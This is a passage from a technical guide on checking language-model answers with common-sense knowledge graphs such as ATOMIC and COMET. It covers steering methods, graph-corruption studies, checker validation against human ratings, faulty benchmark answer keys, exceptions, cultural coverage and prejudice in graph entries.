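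1. The base model writes many sentences for each list of words, 48 in the case of GPT-2 and 10 for Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters.
2. An extraction model finds triples in each sentence. It covers what things are used for, what they can do, where they are and what they are part of.
3. COMET generates 128 candidate tails for each triple, and the sentence gets an average compatibility score, as in ACCENT.
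4. A small auxiliary model learns to predict this final score from the beginning of a sentence.

When the system writes, it combines the base model's probability for each word with the auxiliary model's prediction:

> new probability of a word ∝ base probability × predicted final score if the sentence continues with that word

As an invented example, suppose the sentence so far is "The ant ate the", and the base model gives "telephone" a probability of 0.6 and "crumbs" 0.4. Multiplying these by predicted final scores of 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.18 and 0.28. Dividing each product by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.39 and 0.61, so "crumbs" becomes the more likely word. In the published examples, BOOST generated text about an ant eating a dead fly on a telephone, while an older OpenAI model generated text in which the ant ate the telephone.

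Human raters scored the sentences for common sense from 1 to 4. On one of the two test sets, steering with BOOST raised Alpaca's average from 2.98 to 3.36. In 100 direct comparisons on the other, harder set, raters found ChatGPT's sentence more sensible 53% of the time and BOOST's 30% of the time, though they preferred BOOST's sentences overall.

Steering a model towards plausibility can also make it worse at its task. The version of BOOST trained only on the common-sense score left out more of the required words than a version that was also rewarded for including them. An explanation steered this way might be sensible but fail to answer the question.

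For explanations of behaviour, BOOST's bigger limitation is that its four relations don't cover causes or intentions. BOOST also needs access to the base model's word probabilities, as likelihood scoring does.

### Does the graph cause the gains?

A higher score with a graph doesn't show that the model reasons from the triples. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this by training question-answering systems with ConceptNet, then altering all the triples without retraining the systems. For one of the alterations, they trained a program to make the relations implausible while keeping the system's accuracy high.

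The table shows the results for MHGRN, a system similar to QA-GNN, on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions:

| Version of ConceptNet | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original graph | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped between triples | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced with implausible ones | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Triples redirected to other entries | 52.2% | 67.0% |
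| All but ten triples deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by the trained program | 55.5% | 67.7% |

On OpenBookQA, deleting almost the entire graph lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so most of the six-point gain can't have come from reading the triples when answering. Perhaps training with the graph improved the part of the system that processes text. Replacing the graph's contribution with zeros still gave 66.4% accuracy, which fits this explanation.

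On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, every simple alteration wiped out the gain, so the system did depend on the triples. The trained program preserved a little over half of the gain, but its training rewarded changes that left the answers correct. Raman and colleagues conclude that such systems don't use graphs as people do, and the OpenBookQA results support this better than the CommonsenseQA results do.

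Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, simplified the system instead of corrupting the graph. They used a pruning method to find which parts of three existing graph networks could be removed without losing accuracy. The networks did not need the numerical representations of the concepts, but they did need information about the types of links.

They then built a network that does little more than count. It gives each link a value between 0 and 1, based on the relation and on whether each end belongs to the question or the answer, and adds the values up. Once it has the links, it ignores which concepts they connect. An even simpler version counts how often each kind of link occurs and passes the totals to a small network. All the systems in this table use the language model RoBERTa-large on the same CommonsenseQA test:

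| Graph component | Learned parameters in it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7% |
| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.0% |
| QA-GNN | 2.8 million | 73.4% |
| Adding learned link values | 3,000 | 74.5% |
| Plain count of link types | – | 74.1% |

The graph helped by almost six points here, but counting alone was enough to get the whole gain. This fits the CommonsenseQA results of Raman and colleagues, since changing the relations or deleting links would also change the counts. For someone checking explanations, this means a grounded system may favour an answer because the answer's words have many links to the question, even if those links don't support it. For example, it could favour "comfort" because of its links to "friend".

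The choice of test also makes the graph look more useful. Liu and colleagues point out in their work on generated knowledge that CommonsenseQA was derived from ConceptNet and Social IQA from ATOMIC. Gains tend to shrink when the questions and the graph come from different sources, which is the case when users ask their own questions.

In reply to both studies, Gao and colleagues suggest that systems learn shortcuts because the usual searches give them so many irrelevant triples. If so, better retrieval might lead to better reasoning. Their relevance figures make this plausible, but they didn't repeat the corruption or counting experiments with filtered triples. Raman and colleagues themselves mention the more favourable possibility that the systems are robust to errors in the graph and can use even a weak signal.

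### Do current models still benefit?

Few studies have directly tested ConceptNet or ATOMIC with models from 2025 and 2026. The older results suggest that the benefit shrinks as the language model improves. KagNet added 2.9 points to BERT-base and 1.3 to BERT-large, but only 0.3 to RoBERTa-large, which is within the normal variation between runs. QA-GNN improved RoBERTa-large by more, which shows that the method matters too.

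An apparent gain from adding a graph can also come from uneven tuning. In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) examined Abstract Meaning Representation, which turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning. Earlier work had reported large gains from giving models these graphs, but when Nguyen and colleagues chose training settings the same way for all the systems, models given only the text did as well or better. This result doesn't carry over directly to common-sense graphs, because they can add new information, while a sentence graph only restructures what the model has already read.

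The *Commonsense on Demand* results are the closest to current practice, and they show that added statements can still improve a fairly recent model's answers. Those statements came from the models themselves, so it is still unknown whether ATOMIC entries would work as well, or add anything to what a model can write unaided.

A developer can test whether the graph's content helps a particular system by comparing the system's answers with no added knowledge, with relevant triples, and with the same number of random triples. If random triples help as much as relevant ones, the graph's content isn't responsible for the gain.

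### Why a grounded answer still needs checking

A model given good knowledge may not use it, and its answer can also contain claims unrelated to the supplied triples. Longer answers usually contain more claims to check. In the experiment by Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues, the replies written to express ATOMIC relations were on average 35% longer than the originals, partly because language models tend to be wordy.

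Readers also cannot rely on the graph path that a system presents as the reason for its answer. For questions that MHGRN had answered correctly, Raman and colleagues showed three raters the path it weighted most heavily for each option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths from the original graph averaged about 0.36 for readability and 0.1 for usefulness. The raters agreed only slightly with one another, but the scores are low enough to suggest that the paths explain little.

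Checking an answer against the same graph that informed it adds little evidence because the check is circular. Suppose COMET wrongly suggests "to comfort PersonY" as the friend's motive, a developer puts this in the prompt, and the model repeats it. COMET then gives the checker the same tail, so the wrong claim gets a similarity of 1.

Steering makes this problem worse because the system learns to raise the score that the checker reports. *BOOST* added human ratings for this reason, and its results show how much the two measures can differ. A comparison system trained only to include the required words raised Alpaca's common-sense score from 0.51 to 0.57, about 60% of the increase that BOOST achieved. But its human rating rose by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.38 for BOOST.

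A low score from the same graph is more informative than a high one. If an answer conflicts with the triples in its prompt, the model may have ignored them or noticed that they didn't fit the case, so someone should read the answer to find out which. If the answer agrees with its triples, a judge that played no part in writing it should assess it. The developer should record which triples or statements each prompt contained, so a reviewer can tell when a claim merely repeats them.

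## Testing the checker against human judgment

A checker that did well in a published test can still raise mostly false alarms in use, because bad claims are usually much rarer in real answers than in test sets. Anyone who plans to rely on the checker should compare its verdicts with human judgments on the kind of answers it will check.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a checker has the error rates that Liu and colleagues' results imply for Vera, so it catches 74% of bad sentences and wrongly flags 7.4% of good ones. It meets 1,000 sentences, of which 50 are bad:

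- Of the 50 bad sentences, it flags 37 and misses 13.
- Of the 950 good sentences, it wrongly flags about 70.

Only 37 of its 107 alarms are right, or about 35%. The general formula, where b is the share of bad sentences, is:

> precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b))

The table applies it to 1,000 sentences with different shares of bad ones:

| Bad sentences | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Alarms that are right |
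|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 370 | 37 | 91% |
| 20% | 148 | 59 | 71% |
| 5% | 37 | 70 | 35% |
| 1% | 7 | 73 | 9% |

The top row matches Vera's test, in which half the statements were wrong. The checker is equally good in every row.

The checker can still save work even though only 35% of its flags are correct. A reviewer who reads only the 107 flagged sentences finds 37 of the 50 bad ones, and only about 1.5% of the unflagged sentences are bad. But a system that deleted every flagged sentence would remove almost two good sentences for each bad one.

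The 7.4% is very uncertain because it comes from only 2 false alarms among 27 good statements. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. Among 950 good sentences, that means about 10 to 230 false alarms, and a precision from about 80% down to 14%. A developer can't tell from so few good statements whether the checker is usable.

### A validation procedure

1. Draw a random sample of real answers from the system, split them into claims as the checker would, and set aside those that a factual source can settle.
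2. Have at least five people rate the plausibility of each claim, with the question in view but not the checker's verdict.
3. Measure how well the raters agree.
4. Choose the checker's threshold on one part of the sample, then measure its errors on the rest.
5. Report the errors separately for each relation, such as intentions, feelings and effects.

*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Balepur and colleagues, 2024) examined existing test sets with a protocol that is a good model for the ratings. Five people rated each answer as impossible (1), technically possible (2), plausible (3), likely (4) or very likely (5). Nobody rated more than one answer to the same question, so the raters judged each answer by itself, as a checker usually has to judge a claim. It also helps to let raters mark a claim as making no sense, since badly split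 claims would otherwise get arbitrary scores.

Krippendorff's alpha is a suitable measure of agreement because it works with any number of raters and can count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement among Palta and colleagues' raters was 0.46 on social situations and 0.64 on general common sense, on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. If agreement is low, the developer should look for unclear instructions or missing context.

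The developer then needs a rule for deciding which claims are bad. One option is to count a mean rating of 2 or below as bad and 3 or above as acceptable, and report claims in between as disputed. This keeps borderline claims, such as the one about Maya's friend wanting to comfort her, from counting as clear errors or successes.

A stricter threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall. Suppose that with a stricter threshold, the checker catches half the bad claims and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. In the earlier example, it would raise 25 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so about 72% of its alarms would be correct. That suits a system that acts on alarms automatically, while a human reviewer may prefer to catch more of the bad claims.

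Vera's default threshold of 0.5 was close to the best one on its developers' benchmarks, but it may not be for answers with few errors. Whoever builds the checker should choose the threshold on one set of questions and test it on another, because a threshold may fit one sample well partly by luck. Claims from the same answer should stay in the same set, since they share a situation and often a mistake.

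Measuring recall takes more ratings than measuring precision. Rating 1,000 random claims five times each takes 5,000 ratings, and if 5% of the claims are bad, the sample contains only about 50 bad ones. A measured recall of 74% would then have a margin of error of about 12 points.

Another plan is to run the checker first, then rate all 107 flagged claims and a random 200 of the 893 unflagged ones. This takes less than a third as many ratings and gives the same information about precision. The recall estimate is less precise because each unflagged claim in the sample represents about 4.5 claims. The sample should contain about three missed errors, but the estimated recall would be 89% if it contained one and 58% if it contained six. The raters shouldn't know which claims the checker flagged.

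Each relation in the breakdown also needs enough claims. With 20 claims about intentions, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the report should give the number of claims next to each percentage.

### Social IQA and CommonsenseQA

Collecting ratings is slow, so developers often start with existing test sets. Two of the best known take their material from common-sense graphs.

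Social IQA has 37,588 questions about social situations, each with three options. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, built it from ATOMIC with crowd workers:

1. Workers turned an ATOMIC event into a sentence with names, such as "Alex spilled food all over the floor".
2. Other workers added detail, adapted a question based on one of ATOMIC's nine relations, and wrote correct and incorrect answers.
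3. For further incorrect options, workers correctly answered a different question about the same situation. "Have slippery hands" could explain the spill, for example, but isn't what Alex will want to do next.
4. Workers voted on the right option, and the researchers dropped questions without a majority.

The borrowed answers in the third step make it harder to spot a wrong option from its style alone, but some clues remain. BERT-large chose correctly 45.5% of the time when it was given only the options, while guessing would give 33.3%.

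*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) covers more general knowledge. Each group of questions starts with a ConceptNet concept, such as "river", and three others with the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". For each of the three, a worker wrote a question with that concept as the answer, ruling out the other two, and then added two more wrong options. The original set had 12,247 questions.

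CommonsenseQA is poorly suited to measuring the checker's error rate on each relation because the question writers never saw the relation. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from AtLocation, although it is about social convention. AtLocation also produced 47% of the questions, and only 15% of a sample required knowledge of social conventions. Social IQA is closer to the claims about Maya, though only 12% of its questions ask about motives.

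Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can overstate how well a model would work as a checker. Suppose a model gives three options plausibility scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and only the first is correct. It gets the question right, but as a checker with a threshold of 0.5 it would accept all three.

CommonsenseQA also now does little to distinguish strong models from one another. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) found that even three open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave their chosen answer a probability near 1 on most of the sampled questions.

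### CoCo: recalling, understanding and applying a triple

A model may choose the right option because it remembers a triple, without being able to use it elsewhere. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called CoCo to separate these abilities. It has about 39,000 sets of multiple-choice questions based on ATOMIC triples, each question with five options:

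- **Recall** (18,000 sets) asks for the tail of a triple. For example, what is the effect on PersonX of playing a football game? The answer is that PersonX feels tired.
- **Understanding** (13,060 sets) repeats the question with broader versions of the event, such as playing a sport or doing exercise.
- **Application** (7,942 sets) combines two or three triples. For example, what will PersonX want to do after the effect of playing football? The answer is to take a rest.

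Because each set also tests the triples behind the harder questions, Li and colleagues could measure whether the answers fit together. GPT-4o did best of the seven models they tested:

| Measure | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: single triples answered correctly | 79.8% | 90.5% |
| Understanding: broader versions correct, when the model recalled the triple | 87.4% | 94.4% |
| Reasoning: combined questions correct | 65.2% | 87.8% |
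| Faithfulness: all the triples recalled, when the combined answer was correct | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Application: combined answer correct, when the model recalled all the triples | 75.1% | 93.5% |
| Average | 71.4% | 91.3% |

The faithfulness score means that for about half of the combined questions GPT-4o answered correctly, it had missed at least one of the triples the question was built from. Li and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to hallucination, though in some they found that a model had reached the answer through other valid knowledge. Weak recall also lowers the score, since a model that recalls 80% of single triples would get three unrelated ones right only about half the time.

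The scores also imply that GPT-4o answered about 58% of combined questions correctly when it had missed a triple, compared with 75% when it had recalled them all. So knowing the triples helped, but GPT-4o could often pick the right option without knowing them all. A prompt that told the model to identify the event, recall relevant knowledge and then draw a conclusion raised its average from 71.4% to 75.1%. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so newer models are probably closer to human performance.

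One overall figure is not enough because GPT-4o's recall varied by relation. It recalled 94.0% of the triples about PersonX's intentions but only 71.1% of those about effects on other people. A developer who saw only the 79.8% average would trust the model too much on effects on others and too little on intentions.

Li and colleagues generated the questions automatically, and some are awkward, such as one about "playing tiring events". One of the researchers correctly answered 87 of a sample of 100 questions. Li and colleagues also used Vera to filter the understanding and application questions, so those questions are not an independent test of Vera.

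A high CoCo score is evidence that a model has learned much of ATOMIC and can combine its triples, but it is weak evidence about any particular answer. A model that recalls 94% of intentions could still get the friend's motive wrong, because the score is an average over short, generic events and Maya's case depends on details.

### The answer keys are often doubtful

Testing a checker on a benchmark assumes that the answer key is right. Palta and colleagues sampled 125 questions from Social IQA and 125 from CommonsenseQA and collected 5,000 ratings of the 1,000 options. In 22.4% of the questions in each set, the option with the highest average rating was not the one in the key.

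One of these questions asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. The raters gave "proud" an average of 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the official answer. All three are sensible, so a checker that rejected any of them would be wrong.

The 22.4% is not the share of keys that are plainly wrong. When other people saw all the options together and chose the best, their majority choice matched the key in over 87% of cases. With only five ratings per option, chance can also affect the averages. Four of Ash's raters gave "relieved" a 4 or 5 and one gave it a 2. Without the 2, it would have averaged 4.75, almost level with "proud".

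Palta and colleagues inspected the doubtful questions by hand and found that most had a fault, usually ambiguity or an option that didn't fit the question. Such faults were much rarer in a comparison group of questions. On Social IQA, GPT-4 agreed with the answer key on 90% of the other questions but only 54% of the doubtful ones. People's agreement also fell, from 94% to 71%.

The bigger problem for a checker is that a "wrong" option may be plausible. The second-best option in CommonsenseQA was rated 3.23 on average, above the level for "plausible". If a developer treats every wrong option as a bad claim, a good checker will seem to miss many errors.

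A larger audit, *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025), found more faults. Two researchers reviewed each of the 1,954 questions in Social IQA's development set and judged 576 (29.5%) faulty, most often because the wording was ambiguous or confused who did what. Removing these questions raised GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 90% and that of OpenAI's o1 from 80% to 92%. The audit used the models' answers to help find faults, so part of the rise may come from removing questions that were hard for these models.

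Reviewing every question by hand takes a lot of work, but models can be used to narrow the search. Song and Park replace the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the correct answer obvious. If models still get the question wrong, a person checks it for ambiguity or an error in the answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses statistical signals to rank suspicious questions, and manual inspection confirmed serious flaws in up to 84% of a benchmark's 50 top-ranked questions.

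A developer can similarly use models to find labels worth rechecking in their own test set. But correcting only the labels that differ from the models' answers would bias the set in those models' favour, so a person should also recheck a random sample of the other labels.

### Arguments shift the human standard too

Palta and colleagues' 2025 follow-up, *Arguments that Alter Minds*, found that machine-written arguments can also sway the people whose ratings serve as the standard. The study used 3,000 human and 13,600 model judgments. Arguments in favour of an answer raised people's ratings of wrong answers but lowered their ratings of correct ones, by 0.26 points on Social IQA and 0.44 on CommonsenseQA. The models' ratings of correct answers went up instead. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", people take this to mean that it is only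 plausible.

The ratings without arguments came from the 2024 study, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of these shifts. On Social IQA, the overall change with arguments in favour was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). Even so, raters in a validation test should see only the question and the claim, without the answer's justification or the checker's reasons.

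### Graded ratings instead of one correct choice

Everyday questions often have several good answers, some more common than others. In *The plausibility machine commonsense (PMC) dataset*, Nananukul, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) therefore argue for graded labels from several people instead of a single label of "plausible" or "implausible". *Commonsense Frame Completion* goes further by recording how often people give each answer.

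Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, created this dataset from short sentences with a missing detail, such as the purpose, place, time or tool. For "putting cheese on the pizza", for instance, people might give the purpose as getting nutrition or no longer being hungry. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of 101 questions, grouped answers with the same meaning, and treated the size of each group as its probability. They then compared a model's answers with the human ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

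> D = Σ P(group) × log(P(group) / Q(group))

P is the share of human answers in a group, and Q is the share of model answers. D is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers added one imaginary answer to every group because a group with no model answers would otherwise make D infinite.

Here is an invented example for the motive of Maya's friend:

| Motive | People | Model A | Model B |
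|---|---|---|---|
| To get a laugh | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Revenge | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Attention | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Divergence from people | – | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Both models give the most weight to the most common answer, so both would pass a test with one correct choice. But Model B gives revenge little weight, so as a checker it might reject a motive that nearly a third of people suggested.

On the test questions, a separate group of 30 human answers per question had an average divergence of 0.06, while GPT-4's was 0.66. Models have improved since that comparison.

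Cheng and colleagues also validated the dataset's scoring program by comparing its scores with those based on human grouping and matching. The average Spearman correlation was about 0.73, compared with only about 0.25 for an earlier program that scored ranked lists of answers. The new program was good at detecting missing answers, but its correlation was only about 0.2 when a model had the right answers in the right order and only the proportions were wrong. The researchers tuned the program's settings on 55 questions, then kept them unchanged for the other 46.

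Open answers work well for testing whether a checker knows the range of normal motives. They are less suitable for judging one stated motive, because people may accept an explanation that few would have thought of. If none of 100 people suggested that the friend wanted to comfort Maya, the claim would be unusual, but a developer would still need direct ratings to learn how plausible people find it.

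## Exceptions, culture and faulty entries: where the check misjudges

A checker that does well in tests can still misjudge a particular claim, because the graph describes what people typically do and feel, while an answer concerns one person in one situation. The graph's entries can also reflect the customs and prejudices of the people who wrote them.

### When context reverses an inference

Suppose the question about Maya also said that she had brought the diary to the party and asked her friend to read out the funny parts. The table shows how this changes the answer's three claims, and a fourth that a different answer might have made.

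| Claim | Original question | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| Maya felt humiliated | Plausible | Implausible, because she chose to share the passages |
| Maya wanted to get away | Plausible | Doubtful, because the obvious reason for leaving is gone |
| Her friend meant to comfort her | Doubtful | Still doubtful, though other kind motives now make sense |
| Her friend meant to embarrass her | Plausible | Implausible |

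The first and last claims reverse, but a comparison with COMET could easily miss this. If the extracted head is still "PersonX reads PersonY's diary aloud", every score stays the same, so humiliation still scores 0.82, as in the earlier example.

*Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (2024) proposes that a good measure of causal strength should rise with a supporting detail and fall with a defeating one. This standard works well as a test here, and a developer can apply it by scoring each claim with and without the extra sentence. If the score for humiliation barely changes, the checker is not accounting for the request.

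### How HinderedBy and defeasible-inference data represent exceptions

HinderedBy entries list obstacles to an event, so an entry about a locked diary couldn't explain why a reading of the diary failed to humiliate Maya. Asking what would hinder the humiliation doesn't work well either, because Hwang and colleagues collected obstacles to goals, and people rarely aim to be humiliated.

Hindrances also have exceptions. In one of the researchers' examples, being unable to read would stop someone from writing stories, but that guess fails if the person has written stories before.

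Rudinger and colleagues collected exceptions to the other relations. For 24,000 pairs of an ATOMIC event and an inference, they asked crowd workers for one sentence that made the inference more likely and one that made it less likely. For example, if PersonX has a pool party, a natural inference is that PersonX wanted to spend time with friends. This becomes more likely if the party is for a birthday and less likely if it is a family reunion. This work produced about 43,000 such sentences.

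When other workers judged the updates, they recognised 87% of the strengtheners but only 69% of the weakeners. They mistook 11% of the weakeners for strengtheners, so even people often disagree about what counts as an exception.

The researchers then set language models two tasks:

| Task | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an update strengthens or weakens the inference | 78.3% | 78.2% |
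| Write an update that strengthens or weakens it, as instructed | 61.9% | 78.3% |

The first result is less impressive because the wording of the updates revealed part of the answer. The model, RoBERTa, still scored 77.7% without seeing the event and 65.2% when it saw only the update, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The second task is closer to the work of a careful checker, who thinks of circumstances that would defeat a claim and then looks for them in the question. But for almost half of the inputs, GPT-2 models wrote the same sentence as both a strengthener and a weakener.

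The data cover only the six relations about PersonX, so they contain nothing about how other people feel. To ask about Maya's humiliation, a checker would have to make her PersonX, as with ATOMIC-10x. The data also contain fewer than one weakener per inference on average, so a checker can't use them to look up whether a given detail is an exception. They are better suited to training or testing a model.

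### How well newer models handle exceptions

Newer models are much better at the first task. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) tested several on the part of the data that comes from image captions. GPT-4o scored 92.6%, and people scored 83.6%.

They also split each inference into single facts and asked how the update affected each one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 77.2%, although this version was harder because it allowed "no effect" as a third answer. When GPT-4o misjudged the most affected fact, it still got the whole inference right 75.5% of the time. So a judge can get the overall verdict right and still be wrong about the claim that matters. In the changed Maya example, a judge should see the request and rate "Maya felt humiliated" separately.

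A model that succeeds in one situation may also fail in another. All the models inferred that people who easily touch the top of a train are probably tall, but several failed to infer the same about hikers with long legs who step across several logs at once.

A judge given entries from a graph may also treat them as if they had no exceptions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several leading models did well on many patterns of default reasoning, but that most models either treated general statements as if they had no exceptions or failed to separate default reasoning from strict deduction. A judge could therefore apply an entry about humiliation to Maya despite her request. It makes sense to word such entries with "usually" and to tell the judge to look for exceptions, though a developer should test whether this helps.

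### Unusual answers that are right

Some correct answers look wrong because they are rare. By design, ATOMIC 2020 includes some unusual uses of objects, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. Raters accepted 82.3% of a sample of its object uses, compared with 96.3% for the similar relation in ConceptNet.

Hwang and colleagues attribute the gap to the raters judging whether a statement was true or likely, rather than whether the use was feasible. The raters therefore rejected some of the unusual uses as far-fetched.

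A checker can make the same mistake. "People use popcorn buckets as hats" is a poor description of normal behaviour, but "You could wear a popcorn bucket as a hat" is a reasonable suggestion for someone who needs a cheap costume. A checker that turns both into the same triple can't tell them apart, so it might reject the suggestion as abnormal, or find the hat entry in the graph and approve the false claim about normal use.

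The fix is to keep words like "could" and "usually" when extracting claims, and to ask a judge whether a suggestion would work instead of whether people normally do it. This standard is more lenient, so it should apply only to suggestions. It should not apply to a claim about why Maya's friend acted, because a possible motive is only weak evidence of the actual one.

### Whose common sense is in the graph

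Paid online workers wrote ATOMIC's entries in English, and Hwang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write their new entries. A triple has no place to record whose customs it reflects. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, describe ATOMIC and similar resources as largely Western-centric.

A checker whose graph links funerals only with black clothes would give a low score to the claim "He wore white because he was going to a funeral," even though white is a traditional mourning colour in China.

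Tonga and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by extracting cultural common sense from GPT-4o. They covered China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, with 65 subtopics that included breakfast, wedding gifts and mourning clothes. The method has two stages:

1. GPT-4o writes if-then entries for a country and subtopic, using five relations for what people need to do first, what they do next and what effects follow.
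2. Over three rounds, it adds the steps between two actions and the actions that come afterwards. A program merges actions with nearly the same meaning.

The researchers ran this in English for all five countries, and again in Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian and Japanese. They obtained about 37,000 entries in English and 17,000 in the other languages. Two people from each country then judged a sample for correctness and for whether the entry was specific to the culture:

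| Country | Correct, English | Correct, local language | Specific, English | Specific, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.9% | 85.2% | 80.8% | 59.1% |
| Egypt | 89.2% | 82.8% | 56.9% | 13.4% |
| England | 96.6% | – | 40.0% | – |
| Indonesia | 81.0% | 70.7% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| Japan | 88.3% | 83.4% | 72.7% | 55.9% |

The English entries were correct more often in every country where the researchers compared languages. Most of the Arabic entries were correct but described things that people do in many places, so they would add little to a general graph. A current model might do better than GPT-4o in languages other than English.

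Adding the graph's entries, or chains of entries, to the prompt raised the average accuracy of 12 small models by 0.7 to 1.2 points on multiple-choice questions about Indonesian culture. On questions about Arab culture, the average change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Individual models varied much more, with Arabic entries raising one from 49.3% to 59.6% and lowering another from 49.3% to 37.2%. The Arab questions covered 13 countries but the graph's Arab entries covered only Egypt, which may partly explain the weaker results.

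Story writing improved more. In English, the graph raised human ratings of cultural relevance for all nine combinations of model and country. For stories about Egypt, one model's rating rose from 6.3 to 8.7 out of 10. Gains in the local languages were less consistent, and some scores fell.

These tests measured answering and writing, so the graph's value for checking is unknown. The graph also has no separate relations for intentions or feelings, which limits its use for a case like Maya's. Because GPT-4o wrote the entries, their agreement with another language model's answer may be circular. Tonga and colleagues advise against using the entries in a finished product without weighing the risks, including stereotypes. When native speakers checked 30 entries about weddings and death in each graph, they found no stereotypes in either Chinese graph but judged 20% of the Japanese-language entries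 overgeneralised.

### What kind of person is involved

People within one culture also differ. Maya might enjoy hearing her diary read aloud if she loves attention, but if she is shy, she might be mortified even if she had agreed to it.

Li, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *PCoKG*, built a graph that adds a personality type to each entry. It uses the 16 types of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people by preferences such as introversion or extraversion. The researchers constructed the graph in three steps:

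1. Three language models rated combinations of ATOMIC 2020 events and relations for how much personality would affect the inference. Only combinations that all three rated 6 or higher out of 10 stayed in.
2. A language model played a person of a given type and wrote the inference.
3. Two models debated whether the inference fitted the type, and a third either accepted it or sent it back with feedback.

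The graph has 521,316 entries. In one event, PersonX locks PersonY's keys in PersonY's car. An outgoing PersonX does it for fun, while a more analytical PersonX does it to measure how quickly PersonY responds.

Three psychology graduate students rated 1,440 entries on a scale from 0 to 2. The entries averaged 1.78 for coherence and 1.63 for fit with the personality type. In a dialogue test, using a model trained on the graph instead of COMET made replies slightly closer to the reference replies. On one measure of shared word sequences, the gains ranged from 0.15 to 1.07 points out of 100.

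The ratings show that the entries match the theory of the types, not that they match how real people behave. No people of those types wrote any of the entries, and psychologists have criticised the questionnaire. The analytical type's reason for locking away the keys reads like a caricature.

PCoKG is therefore more useful to a checker as a warning than as evidence. If its inferences for an event differ greatly between personality types, the verdict should be that the claim depends on the person. A checker should not guess someone's type from a short description and then treat the entries for that type as facts about them. When the question describes Maya's character, giving that description to a general model is simpler than using PCoKG.

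### Prejudiced entries, and how they reach COMET

People who write common-sense entries sometimes record prejudices. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, measured such prejudice in ConceptNet and in GenericsKB, which also supplied training data for Vera. They gathered more than 100,000 ConceptNet triples and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences about 329 groups, defined by origin, religion, gender or profession.

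Two programs classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral. One measured sentiment, the general tone of the words, and the other measured regard, the attitude towards the group. For each group, the score for negative overgeneralisation is:

> score = 100 × negative statements about the group / all statements about the group

A matching score covers positive statements, because "British people are brilliant" is also an overgeneralisation. The researchers measured disparity as the variation between groups in the number of statements and in these scores.

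| Source | Not neutral by sentiment | Not neutral by regard |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| GenericsKB | 36.5% | 38.6% |

The averages hide much higher figures for some groups. In ConceptNet, up to 17% of the statements about a single group showed negative regard.

These percentages are rough estimates of prejudice. When the regard program labelled a ConceptNet statement as prejudiced, human raters agreed only 34% of the time, and the program missed 30% of the statements they considered prejudiced. A statement about the dangers of a job, for example, can have a negative tone without being unfair.

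The prejudice passes into COMET. Mehrabi and colleagues tested a version trained on ConceptNet by generating about 112,000 statements about the same groups. The output included the claims that Muslims cause terrorism and that Mexicans cause poverty. About a quarter of the statements about religious groups showed negative regard.

Overall, 37% of COMET's statements were not neutral by the sentiment measure, compared with 4.5% in ConceptNet. This difference doesn't prove that training increased the prejudice, because the researchers queried COMET equally on all 34 relations, including those for causes and desires, while much of ConceptNet consists of neutral links between words.

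Removing every non-neutral triple before training raised the share of the model's statements that human raters judged neutral only from 55.8% to 60.5%, and it lowered the raters' quality score from 55.8% to 49.9%. The filter doesn't distinguish prejudices from sound statements with a positive or negative tone, so it removes both.

Mehrabi and colleagues did not measure ATOMIC separately. ATOMIC's events are mostly about PersonX, so they leave less room for claims about named groups, but the workers may still have pictured a particular kind of person. For ATOMIC 2020, Hwang and colleagues had workers remove prejudiced descriptions of people from three of the relations imported from ConceptNet. This lowers the risk in those relations but not in the rest of the graph.

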